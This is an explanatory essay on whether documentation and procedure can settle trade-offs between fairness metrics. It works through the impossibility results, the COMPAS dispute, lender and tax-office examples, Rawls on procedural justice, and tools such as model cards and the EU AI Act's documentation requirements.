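# Can documentation and process settle trade-offs between fairness metrics, or is normative judgement needed?

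## Fairness metrics and why they conflict

Algorithmic fairness studies how predictive systems treat different groups of people and what fair treatment would be. Courts use such systems to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, banks to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and public offices to choose which files to review more closely. In the simplest case, the system flags some people and not others. A fairness metric is a number that compares how often the system flags members of different groups, such as men and women, or how often it makes mistakes about them.

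Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, note that neither the international standards nor the research literature offers a universal definition of fairness, and that a system cannot always meet more than one definition at a time. When the predicted outcome occurs more often in one group than another, several common metrics cannot all be equal across those groups, so somebody has to decide which to favour within the limits of what is mathematically possible. Some people expect documentation, audits, review boards and fair procedures to handle that decision, while others hold that it needs moral argument about what fairness requires.

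### What the metrics measure

Suppose a tax office wants to find returns with serious errors. It uses a system that flags some taxpayers, whom the office then inspects. Each taxpayer falls into one of four groups. A true positive is a flagged taxpayer whose return has serious errors, and a false positive is a flagged taxpayer whose return does not. A false negative is a taxpayer whose return has serious errors but who is not flagged. A true negative is a taxpayer who is not flagged and whose return has no serious errors.

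Groups A and B each have 1,000 taxpayers. A contains 500 real cases and B contains 200, so their base rates (the share of a group that really has the property the system predicts) are 50% and 20%. In Setting 1, the system flags 400 people correctly and 100 wrongly in A, and 160 correctly and 40 wrongly in B.

The common metrics all use these counts. They differ mainly in the denominator, that is, in whom they count an error against.

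- Among everyone in the group: demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds when the system flags equal shares of each group. Here it flags 50% of A and 20% of B. The false positive share is the share of the whole group that the system flags wrongly, 10% in A and 4% in B. Amsterdam chose this measure for its welfare check.
- Among people who have the property: the true positive rate is the share that the system catches. It is 80% in both groups.
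- Among people who lack the property: the false positive rate is the share that the system flags anyway. It is 20% in A (100 of 500) and 5% in B (40 of 800).
- Among people with a flag: predictive parity holds when the same share of flags is correct in each group. That share, the positive predictive value or PPV, is 80% in both.

Many systems give each person a risk score, then flag those who score above a cut-off. The score is calibrated if people with the same score, say 7 out of 10, turn out to be real cases equally often in every group. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibration and predictive parity sound alike, but a system can satisfy one without the other. If most of the flagged people in one group score far above the cut-off and most of those in the other score just above it, their flags will be correct at different rates, even though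 each score means the same thing in both groups.

Setting 1 therefore looks fair to an inspector, who can draw the same conclusion from a flag whichever group the taxpayer belongs to, but unfair to an honest taxpayer in A, who is four times as likely to be inspected as an honest taxpayer in B.

Suppose the office objects to that and raises the cut-off for A alone. In Setting 2, the system correctly flags 250 people in A and wrongly flags 25, while the results for B stay the same.

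| | A, Setting 1 | A, Setting 2 | B, both settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 400 | 250 | 160 |
| False positives | 100 | 25 | 40 |
| False negatives | 100 | 250 | 40 |
| True negatives | 400 | 475 | 760 |
| Share of group with a flag | 50% | 27.5% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| False positive share | 10% | 2.5% | 4% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 91% | 80% |

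Honest taxpayers in both groups now have the same 5% risk of being flagged. But the system misses half of A's faulty returns and a fifth of B's, and a flag on a member of A is now stronger evidence than a flag on a member of B. The false positive share has also reversed, so by that measure B now bears more wrong flags. Overall, the office wrongly flags 75 fewer honest people and misses 150 more faulty returns. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of error is, which the table does not measure.

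### The identity behind the example

Chouldechova showed, in a three-line derivation, that an equation links four of the quantities above in every group, for any system. The tax office therefore did not run into this problem through a mistake of its own.

Let a group have N members and a base rate p, so that it contains pN real cases. The system catches a share TPR (the true positive rate) of them, which gives TPR × pN true positives. If a share PPV of all flags is correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiply the true positives by that ratio to get the number of false positives, then divide by the (1 − p)N people who lack the property:

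false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In Setting 1, this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. In Setting 2, it gives 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% for group A. All three match the table.

The factor p/(1 − p) is the odds of being a real case, which depend on the population and which the designer cannot change. If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate, the ratio of their false positive rates must equal the ratio of those odds, here four to one. The false positive rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal, the PPV is 100% (no wrong flags) or the system catches nobody. Moving a common cut-off does not help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates the error rates for a calibrated score with base rates of 50% and 30% and finds a gap at every cut-off. Separate cut-offs for each group can close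 the gap, as in Setting 2, but only by giving up something else.

Any two of the three can hold together. For example, the tax office could keep PPV at 80% in both groups and lower A's false positive rate to 5%. By the identity, A's true positive rate would then have to be 20%. The office could achieve this by discarding three quarters of the 500 flags in Setting 1 at random, leaving 100 correct flags and 25 wrong ones. No tax office would do that, but a milder form of the same problem affects more realistic rules. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) contains a proof that even the best rule that equalises the predictive value of both flags and non-flags between groups treats people inconsistently within all but one of the groups. It flags someone at lower risk and passes over someone at higher risk in the same group.

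### The impossibility results

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved the counterpart for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They showed that a scoring method can satisfy three conditions together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The first condition is calibration within each group, so that, for example, 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 have the property being predicted. The second is that the average score among people who have the property is the same in both groups, and the third is that the average score among people who lack it is the same in both groups.

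The tax office example can be used to show the proof. Calibration implies that the scores in a group add up to the number of real cases in it. Let x be the average score of honest taxpayers and y the average score of real cases, with both averages the same across groups by assumption. Group A then gives 500x + 500y = 500, and group B gives 800x + 200y = 200. These simplify to x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1, so x = 0 and y = 1. Every honest taxpayer must therefore score zero and every real case one, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be equivalent and less extreme solutions would exist. The proof does not depend on how the scores are computed, so it applies to human inspectors as well as software.

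Demographic parity can conflict with both calibration and equal error rates. The average of a calibrated score equals the base rate, 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B, so no calibrated score can have the same average in both. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that a system can combine demographic parity with equal true positive and false positive rates only when base rates are equal or when the system picks at random. They illustrate this with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 would repay on time, and of 2,000 young workers, 200 would. At one operating point, the bank preselects 30% of the good payers and 30% of the bad payers in each group, and so 30% of each group overall, but this is no better than drawing lots. Many legal and professional frameworks rely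 on demographic parity because an auditor can compute it without knowing who would have repaid. Bargh and his co-authors therefore urge users to examine base rates before enforcing it.

These results are easy to overstate, because some fairness metrics can be satisfied together. *Maximal Fairness* (Defrance and De Bie, 2023) examines which of seven common metrics for yes-or-no decisions can be equalised exactly at the same time, across a real range of base rates and without making the system trivial. Every pair can, as can five sets of three, but no set of four. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that any two of three notions of fairness conflict. The two findings are compatible because the notions in the second paper are broader. For example, its "equal error rates" covers both true and false positive rates and requires equality at every possible cut-off. It is still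 possible to equalise flag rates and true positive rates, for instance, if false positive rates can differ between groups.

### COMPAS

The dispute that made these theorems famous was about COMPAS, a tool that scores US criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the following two years. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that the tool was right about equally often for white and black defendants (59% and 63%), but that its mistakes differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated 23% of white defendants and 45% of black defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants as low risk.

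Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, ran its own analysis of the same data. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company rejected the charge of racial bias on the ground that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be right for either group. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the score was calibrated.

Both sides had their numbers broadly right. Chouldechova confirmed calibration and predictive parity at the relevant cut-offs, as well as the unequal error rates. Some imbalance was unavoidable because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for black and 39% for white defendants. The identity also allows a rough estimate of its size. With equal PPV and equal true positive rates, those base rates would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The observed ratio was nearly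 2 to 1, larger than the base rates required, mostly because a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones scored above the cut-off.

Base rates are measurements and can be wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies an error in how ProPublica assembled its data that raised the overall two-year reoffending rate to 45.1%, from a corrected 36.2%. The error distorted the predictive values but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. Disputes over which metric to use are therefore partly about which data to trust. "Reoffending" in such data usually means a new arrest, which also depends on where police look for crime.

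Matsui Smola and Smola note that by the 1970s, researchers studying educational and employment tests had already proposed competing definitions of fairness and proved them incompatible.

### Is the conflict mild in practice?

The impossibility theorems concern exact equality between groups, which hardly anyone needs. A gap of two or three percentage points might trouble no one, so the impossibility may have little practical importance.

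Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) make the best case for this view in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They asked when the gaps between groups in false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV could all be small. Allowing gaps of up to 5 points, they found many workable combinations of rates for groups whose base rates differed by up to 10 points, and in some cases by up to 20. They then searched five real datasets, ranging from Ukrainian school exams to Taiwanese loans, for sets of people that a system could flag while keeping all three gaps small and losing no precision. Of 32 pairings of a prediction task with a sensitive attribute, 29 had such a set for at least one number of flags.

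Whether a solution existed depended on more than the size of the base-rate gap. Data on commuting times in New York allowed a solution across racial groups whose base rates differed by more than 20 percentage points, but data from one Ukrainian exam allowed none between girls and boys, whose base rates were 4% and 11%. Solutions were easier to find when base rates were near 50%, when the model was more precise, and when the office could assign few flags.

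This is consistent with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. They also proved that a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. They did not put practical numbers on "nearly", but Bell and colleagues in effect supplied some.

However, the search used the true outcomes to pick its sets of people. It shows that a fair selection exists, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to build a model that finds it. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, object that the argument assumes a classifier that can produce any assignment of labels. They instead adjusted the predictions of real trained models, aiming to keep gaps in four metrics (demographic parity, true positive rate, false positive rate and PPV) within 5 points.

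They largely succeeded, with a small overshoot on PPV, but lost a lot of accuracy. On the COMPAS data, accuracy fell from 68% to 61%. A rule that flags nobody would be right roughly 55% of the time in that data, so the adjustment removed about half of the model's advantage over that rule. On American income data with five groups, accuracy fell from 79% to 69%. Even a benchmark that used the test outcomes did hardly better, which suggests that the loss comes more from the constraints and the models than from the technique. With a harder combination of metrics and a looser margin of 10 points, accuracy dropped by 21 points.

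Their tables also show that gaps can widen on metrics a method does not control. One comparison method enforced only demographic parity on the COMPAS data. Accuracy fell by one point, the gap in flag rates fell from 28 points to 6, and the gaps in true and false positive rates shrank to 4 points or less, but the gap in PPV rose from 7 points to 15. The method that controlled all four metrics also widened a gap it did not control. Among people the system did not flag, the difference between groups in the share who were real cases rose from 3 points to 15.

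Matsui Smola and Smola generalize this pattern by proving that if the groups' data differ at all, a system can satisfy every item on a finite list of fairness criteria and still violate some criterion that is not on it. They also prove a lower bound for approximate fairness in yes-or-no decisions. The gap in flag rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates in either group. For the tax office, if a system catches 80% of real cases in B and wrongly flags 5% of the honest, the gaps must add up to at least 0.3 × 0.75, or 22.5 percentage points. If the base rates were 5 points apart, the minimum would be under 4 points.

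So the conflict is mild in some places and severe in others, and an office with enough data can find out which it faces. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that standard metrics often flag violations in small subgroups that are only noise, and argues for statistical tests instead of bare comparisons. For example, the 80% true positive rate in group B is based on 200 real cases, so its standard error is nearly 3 points. With 20 real cases, the standard error would be about 9 points, and a 5-point margin would mean little.

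The theorems do not rule out joint improvement. Suppose the tax office buys better data, and the new system flags 375 people correctly and 42 wrongly in A, and 160 correctly and 28 wrongly in B. True positive rates are now 75% and 80%, PPV is 90% and 85%, and false positive rates are 8.4% and 3.5%. Honest people in both groups are less likely to be wrongly flagged than in Setting 1, and the gap between their risks has shrunk from 15 points to about 5. The groups are within 5 points of each other on all three metrics, despite base rates 30 points apart. However, the system misses 25 more cases in A than it did in Setting 1, and an honest taxpayer in A is still 2.4 times as likely to face an inspection as one in B. The system passes if the margin is measured in points, but as a ratio the disparity is larger than in the COMPAS figures that ProPublica objected to. Bell and colleagues advise settling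 the margin in advance, with the people affected and with experts in the field, but someone also has to decide whether to measure it in points or as a ratio.

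## What it means to settle a trade-off

Someone who says that an office has settled a trade-off between fairness metrics may mean any of four things:

- The choice is visible. People outside the office can find out which metric it favours and what that costs.
- Someone must answer for it.
- It is legitimate. People who think it mistaken still have reason to accept it, because of who made it and how.
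- It is correct. Fairness requires this choice, or at least permits it.

The second sense has a standard definition in the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency alone is not accountability, because it does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise what the actor discloses. Consultation does not qualify either, because it gathers views before a decision is made rather than holding the actor to account afterwards.

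In the third sense, "legitimacy" means a decision's claim to acceptance, for which popularity is neither necessary nor sufficient. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the word differently, for the widespread belief among people subject to a power that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. Legitimacy is also a weaker idea than justice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* points out, a decision can be legitimate because of how people made it and still not be fully just.

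### A lender with two rules

Suppose a lender refuses loans to applicants whom a system flags as likely to default. Group A has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 would default. Group B has 4,000, of whom 400 would default. The lender can choose between two lawful rules.

Rule 1 achieves predictive parity because 62.5% of flags are correct in each group. The system catches three quarters of the future defaulters in both groups, but it wrongly flags 90 of the 800 reliable applicants in A (about 11%) and 180 of the 3,600 in B (5%). Rule 2 raises the cut-off for A until the false positive rates match at 5%. The lender then refuses 50 fewer reliable applicants in A and lends to 50 more people who will default. If a repaid loan earns €1,000 and a default costs €10,000, Rule 2 costs the lender €450,000 more than Rule 1.

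Assume for the moment that Rule 2 is the fairer one, and consider four ways the choice might go.

1. The managers study the question, adopt Rule 2 for good reasons and tell nobody.
2. They adopt Rule 1 because it is more profitable, and publish the error rates, the alternative and their reason.
3. The lender is a cooperative whose applicants are members, and it holds a vote. Rule 2 would add about €100 to each borrower's costs. Group B votes for Rule 1 and wins by four to one.
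4. The managers adopt Rule 2, publish it and answer for it to a financial supervisor who can fine them, but they consult no applicants.

| | Visible | Answerable | Legitimate | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 2 in secret | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rule 1 with full documentation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rule 1 by majority vote | Yes | Partly | Disputed | No |
| Rule 2 without consultation | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |

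In the secret case, a rejected applicant cannot tell a careful policy from prejudice. Abiri treats this opacity as a legitimacy problem in itself, because people who cannot get reasons experience even accurate decisions as arbitrary. The lender could become answerable without publishing its rule if it explained the rule to the supervisor in confidence.

In the documented case, by contrast, anyone can read how much unfairness the lender accepts for €450,000, but nobody can make it do anything about it. According to Bovens, being held to account differs from merely giving out information because it carries the possibility of consequences. These can be informal, including bad publicity, so the lender might count as accountable if a newspaper took up the story and pressed the managers for a justification. The profit motive does not show that Rule 1 is wrong, since a lender can pick the right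 metric for a bad reason. The "No" in the last column comes only from the assumption about Rule 2.

The cooperative's managers answer to its members, but the majority that made the choice answers to no one. Every member had a vote, which is a common reason to consider a decision legitimate. But Rawls (1999) argues in *A Theory of Justice* that the result of a vote can bind citizens without being right, and that "they do not submit their judgment to it". He also argues that the duty to comply with unjust laws depends on the burden of injustice falling more or less evenly on different groups over time, and that this duty is doubtful for permanent minorities that have suffered injustice for years. If A loses every vote like this one in the cooperative, its members have little reason to accept the next. Rawls was writing about citizens, who cannot easily leave, whereas members of a cooperative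 can leave if another lender will take them.

Whether the decision in the last case is legitimate depends on which theory of legitimacy one accepts. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, retell the psychologists Lind and Tyler's story about a woman who left court angry because the judge had dismissed her traffic ticket, the best possible result for her, without hearing her evidence. On theories that base legitimacy on participation, she has a valid complaint, and so do the applicants whom the lender never asked. On other theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups under public justification, all that matters is whether reasonable people could accept the decision, and Rule 2 might meet that test. Abiri adds that companies become less arbitrary when they borrow procedures such as appeals from public institutions, but that they do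 not thereby explain why they should hold the power at all. His main examples are platforms that govern public speech. A lender deciding where to put its own money has a better claim to decide alone, but that claim has limits.

### Three kinds of procedural justice

The cases presuppose that whether a choice is correct doesn't depend on how it was made. But sometimes a procedure can guarantee a fair result or even create one, and Rawls distinguishes three possibilities.

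The first is perfect procedural justice, where there is a standard of fairness that does not depend on the procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it. For example, several people want to divide a cake, and a fair division is an equal one. If the person who cuts the cake takes the last piece, he will cut equal slices, because that gets him the largest piece he can hope for.

A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. It too has an independent standard, which is that courts should convict people if and only if they are guilty. But no set of rules guarantees this, so a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person.

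In pure procedural justice, there is no standard for a just outcome apart from the procedure itself. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, any final distribution of money is fair. Rawls stresses that they must actually place the bets. Almost any distribution could have come from fair gambling, so that possibility doesn't show that a distribution is fair. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, explains that the fairness of the procedure makes the outcome just in such cases, while in a trial or a cake division the justice of the outcome makes the procedure good.

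Testing a system against an already chosen metric is close to the cake case, because an auditor can get the answer, apart from sampling noise, by counting errors. Choosing the metric is harder to classify, because people disagree about the standard itself.

The choice of metric is not like a fair bet, where any result of a fair process is fair. If the cooperative followed proper procedure and voted to refuse all applicants from A, hardly anyone would call that fair, so some standard independent of the vote must exist, at least for extreme options. That makes the choice look more like a trial. But a trial decides a question of fact, so new evidence can later show that the court got it wrong, whereas no such evidence could show that the lender should have picked the other rule.

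Rawls's intermediate category, quasi-pure procedural justice, fits better. Principles of justice exclude some laws, and any law in the remaining range is just provided that a legislature has actually enacted it in ways that a just constitution authorises. One of his examples is the rate at which a society should save for later generations, where the principles exclude extremes but don't give an exact figure. In the lender's case, a blanket refusal of A falls outside the range, while Rules 1 and 2 may both fall inside it. If they do, a proper vote between them would settle the matter in every sense, including correctness.

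This raises two problems for anyone who hopes to leave the choice to procedure. A lender's board is not a legislature under a just constitution, so it needs some other source of authority. And Rawls could mark out a range only because he had already argued for principles of justice. He says that without an independent standard of the desired outcome, the problem of designing a constitution is not well posed. Someone therefore has to explain why Rule 1 is within the range, given that it makes a reliable applicant in A more than twice as likely to be refused as one in B.

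### The argument for normative judgement

The case that process cannot do all the work has five steps:

1. No system can satisfy all the fairness metrics at once.
2. Any system therefore favours some of them over others.
3. Neither mathematics nor data determines which it should favour.
4. A record or a check reports or tests a choice, but supplies no ranking of the metrics.
5. The ranking therefore comes from a value judgement.

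Step 1 rests on the impossibility results, so it holds only where base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024) argues, with cautious optimism, that fairness is feasible over time because collective efforts can remove the inequalities that feed into such decisions. If A's members came to default as rarely as B's, the lender's dilemma would disappear, but the lender has to process this year's applications before that happens. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, wants to change the method of algorithmic fairness from formal comparisons to substantive questions about justice. In that spirit, the lender might offer flagged applicants a smaller loan instead of turning them away. Reliable applicants in A would still be wrongly flagged more often than those in B, so the argument would still hold, but less would be at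 stake because each wrong flag would do less harm.

On step 2, Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, draws on the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan to connect metrics with the interests of different people. In the COMPAS dispute, judges and parole officers want a high-risk label to be right as often as possible, while defendants worry about getting one by mistake. Even a system designed without fairness in mind has error rates that suit some people better than others, so declining to choose does not avoid the problem. A compromise that leaves moderate gaps on every metric also gives each metric some weight.

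The lender's figures illustrate step 3. Rule 2 costs the lender €9,000 for each additional reliable applicant it accepts. Data can establish that cost, but not whether the lender ought to bear it. If the managers say they will choose whichever rule is more profitable, they have made a value judgement that a wrongful refusal matters only for the interest it loses them. If a statute determines the choice, legislators made the judgement. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise concludes that metrics make discussions of justice more concrete but cannot replace judgement about which metric to select.

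Wong goes further and argues that better algorithms cannot resolve the disagreement, because it is about values, not how to achieve them. That is right in principle but can mislead in practice, because a more accurate model might make the judgement much easier, even though people would still have to make it. If the model cut the price from €9,000 to €200, people who disagree bitterly at the first figure might all accept the second.

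### Procedures that decide

Step 4 is true of a log, a published table of error rates or a test against a fixed threshold, but as it stands it is false of procedures that end in a decision. Even holding someone to account can go beyond checking. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen's description of accountability as including "formulating and applying normative standards". A supervisor who tells the lender that a gap of more than three points in false positive rates is unacceptable has supplied part of a ranking. The decision diagrams Ferrara cites, which guide practitioners to a metric, also supply a ranking, as does a review board with the power to choose.

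In these examples, the ranking clearly comes from the supervisor, whoever drew the diagram or the members of the board. Its source is less clear in a vote, because voters may consider only their own interests. Group B can outvote A without anyone asking what is fair. If a procedure could turn selfish votes into fair outcomes, nobody would need to judge fairness, and step 5 would fail. Rawls considers this possibility by comparing legislatures with markets. In an ideal market, traders who care only about their own gain produce an efficient result, even if none of them has an opinion about efficiency. But as far as he can see, no rules would reliably lead legislators with narrow group interests to just laws, so a just constitution has to rely to some extent on people who try to judge what is just.

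The method of counting votes also matters. Caiata and colleagues study groups that repeatedly choose one option for everybody, and propose a procedure inspired by Rawls's pure procedural justice. Each of N people adds 1/N to the probability that the group will choose their favourite option. If the cooperative drew its rule this way each month, Rule 2 would apply in one month out of five on average, whereas under majority voting it would never apply. Both procedures give every member equal weight, but A's prospects differ greatly between them, so choosing a procedure already means choosing how much protection a minority gets.

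The equal-share procedure never selects a compromise that is everyone's close second choice. Caiata and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for representation and do not consider it a defect. Their experiments suggest that it usually reduces total welfare or equality of outcomes only slightly. But they also prove that equal voice and outcome-based notions of fairness can conflict, and conclude that fairness requires explicit normative choices.

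A coin toss is a harder case for step 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a challenge from the philosopher David Estlund, who notes that flipping a coin is also a fair procedure, so fairness alone cannot show what is special about democratic decisions. If the lender tossed a coin to choose between Rules 1 and 2, nobody would have to rank them, so strictly the argument fails as worded. But somebody would still have to decide that these two rules were eligible and a blanket refusal of A was not, and that chance was an acceptable way to choose between them. Both are judgements about what is fair. The repaired argument is that a procedure that decides depends on the normative judgement of the people who take part in it or of those who designed it.

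### Judgement without theory

A normative judgement is a judgement about what is fair or what someone ought to do. It follows from the repaired argument that somebody has to make one, but not who must make it or how. A loan officer who thinks that saving €9,000 does not justify turning away a reliable borrower has made such a judgement, and so has a board that adopts Rule 2 after an hour's discussion. Neither has used a moral theory, which is a systematic account of what is right or just from which such judgements follow.

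People can also agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one view on which this is enough for legitimacy. Two board members may both vote for Rule 2, one because she thinks a refusal hurts a family more than a default hurts the lender, and the other because he thinks reliable applicants should not suffer for other people's defaults, whatever the total harm.

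Judgement without theory also need not be arbitrary, because other people can test the reasons for it. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tested language models' reasons in this way, using moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. They identified the type of argument a model gave for its verdict, asked it the standard critical questions for that type, and scored the replies on whether the premises were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. An argument from overall welfare and an argument from duty could both score well. Across nine models and 200 dilemmas, the test caught contradictions and false premises, and the most common weakness was insufficient grounds. A board could question its own reasons similarly, but good defences of Rule 1 and Rule 2 might both pass, which would leave the two rules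 unranked.

Moral theory might help here, but the claim that the lender needs it requires further argument. Its advocates could argue from consistency. If the lender gives up €9,000 to avoid one wrongful refusal of a mortgage but will not give up €500 to avoid one for a car loan, it should be able to explain the difference. A theory could explain it, but so could precedents built up case by case, as in the courts, so advocates of theory have to show that theory does this better. The theory would also have to be definite enough to settle the choice between Rule 1 and Rule 2, and people who reject the theory would need some reason to accept the result. Wong observes that philosophical traditions disagree deeply about what fairness is, and would leave the decision to public deliberation under conditions meant to make it fair.

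Judging fairness without a theory is difficult too, because people are likely to disagree about the less obvious cases. Nearly everyone can see that refusing everyone in group A is unfair, but it is much less obvious whether fairness permits a false positive rate of 11% in one group and 5% in the other.

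## Documentation: what a written record of the choice can do

A lender that accepts unequal false positive rates can at least record that choice, the alternative it rejected and why. Researchers and governments have designed several kinds of document that could hold such a record, but only some have a place for the reasons behind a choice of metric.

### Model cards, datasheets and registers

A model card is a one- or two-page document that developers publish with a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed sections on the model's intended use, data, ethical considerations and performance, with results for separate groups and for combinations such as older women.

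The part on metrics comes closest to addressing fairness trade-offs. Developers should explain why they chose the measures they report over others, and why they chose their cut-offs. Mitchell and colleagues point out that those who run a surveillance system may care most about missing nobody, while those under surveillance may care most about false alarms. They recommend listing all the error rates and explaining which ones had priority during development, and why.

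That explanation is easy to leave out. The paper's own sample card, for a model that detects smiles in photos, lists four error rates by age and gender and notes that they correspond to different definitions of fairness, but does not rank the four rates.

Datasheets do a similar job for data. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component with a sheet of its operating characteristics. Their questions include why a dataset was created, how the collectors obtained and checked each item, which subpopulations they identified, and how the dataset will be maintained. The answers matter for fairness metrics because base rates come from data. For example, a datasheet for the lender might show that group A's 20% default rate describes only people whom earlier loan officers had accepted.

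Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because they hope that answering the questions will make creators reflect while they can still make changes. They also warn that a datasheet is neither a checklist nor proof of what a dataset contains.

A public algorithm register is a website where an authority lists the systems it uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in September 2020. Entries describe a system's purpose, data, human oversight and risks in plain language, and Amsterdam's register included an entry for Smart Check, the city's welfare check. Registers meet a more basic need than model cards, since people can't object to the metric in a system they have never heard of. But an entry can meet the register's standards for completeness without mentioning that the authority considered another metric.

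### A path through the Fairness Compass

These documents describe a choice that somebody has already made. In *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021), Ruf and Detyniecki, two researchers at the insurer AXA, presented the "Fairness Compass", a decision tree to help people make that choice. Users answer a series of questions that lead to a metric, and an online version lets them highlight their path and attach a reason to each answer. Ruf and Detyniecki call the procedure straightforward, but say they do not want to impose one solution.

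Suppose the lender uses it to choose between Rule 1, which equalises the share of correct flags, and Rule 2, which equalises false positive rates.

| Question | The lender's answer | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Does a policy, such as a quota, call for equal representation? | No | Whether the lender ought to correct existing inequalities |
| Do base rates differ, and should the metric reflect that? | Yes, 20% of A and 10% of B default, and it should | Facts about defaults, and who should bear the effects of past discrimination |
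| Are there reliable data on the true outcome? | Yes, for past borrowers | Mostly facts, plus a view of how reliable is reliable enough |
| Does fairness depend more on precision (another name for PPV) or recall (the true positive rate)? | Precision | Whose interests come first |
| Does the system produce a score or a yes-or-no label? | A label | Practical needs |

This path leads to the family of metrics that includes predictive parity, and so to Rule 1. If the lender had answered the second question differently, because it attributed A's higher default rate to historical discrimination and wanted to make up for it, the compass would have led to demographic parity. Rule 2 nearly satisfies that metric, flagging 14% of A and 12% of B, whereas Rule 1 flags 24% and 12%.

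The question about precision and recall is harder to answer. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest that precision often matters more when a positive prediction harms people, as in fraud investigations, and recall when it helps them, as in loan approvals. However, a loan decision fits both descriptions. A flag that blocks an application harms the applicant, which favours equal precision and Rule 1. An approval helps the applicant, which favours approving equal shares of the reliable applicants in each group. Rule 2 does this, approving 95% of them in both groups, while Rule 1 approves 89% in A and 95% in B. The lender can therefore justify either rule by changing which outcome it calls positive.

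The general rule is also doubtful in itself. Ruf and Detyniecki recommend high and equal precision in fraud detection to limit wrongful suspicion. But in the first tax office example, honest taxpayers in A faced far more inspections than those in B even though precision was high and equal. The recommendation rests on a contestable judgement about what people under suspicion are owed, and a user who follows the compass's arrows adopts that judgement, perhaps without noticing. A critic who sees the highlighted path, however, can identify the exact answer she rejects, which is harder when a committee reached the decision in conversation.

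### What European rules require

In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission published the voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Under the guidelines, developers should evaluate trade-offs "in terms of their risk to ethical principles", and any decision about them should be "reasoned and properly documented". The decision-maker must answer for the choice and keep reviewing it. If developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, they should not go ahead with the system in that form. Documentation cannot satisfy that last condition, because somebody has to judge what is ethically acceptable.

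The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market. Annex IV lists the required contents, including "the decisions about any possible trade-off made regarding the technical solutions adopted" to comply with the Act's requirements for such systems. Those requirements cover matters such as data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, but do not include equality on any particular fairness metric. A provider might therefore describe a trade-off between accuracy and robustness under this item and leave out the one between Rules 1 and 2.

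Other items in Annex IV make that omission harder to defend. The provider must give its reasons for key design choices, state what the system optimises for, report the metrics it used to test for potentially discriminatory impacts, and explain why its performance metrics are appropriate for the system. These requirements are close to what Mitchell and colleagues recommended. But the provider prepares this file for the authorities, and a rejected applicant has no general right to read it.

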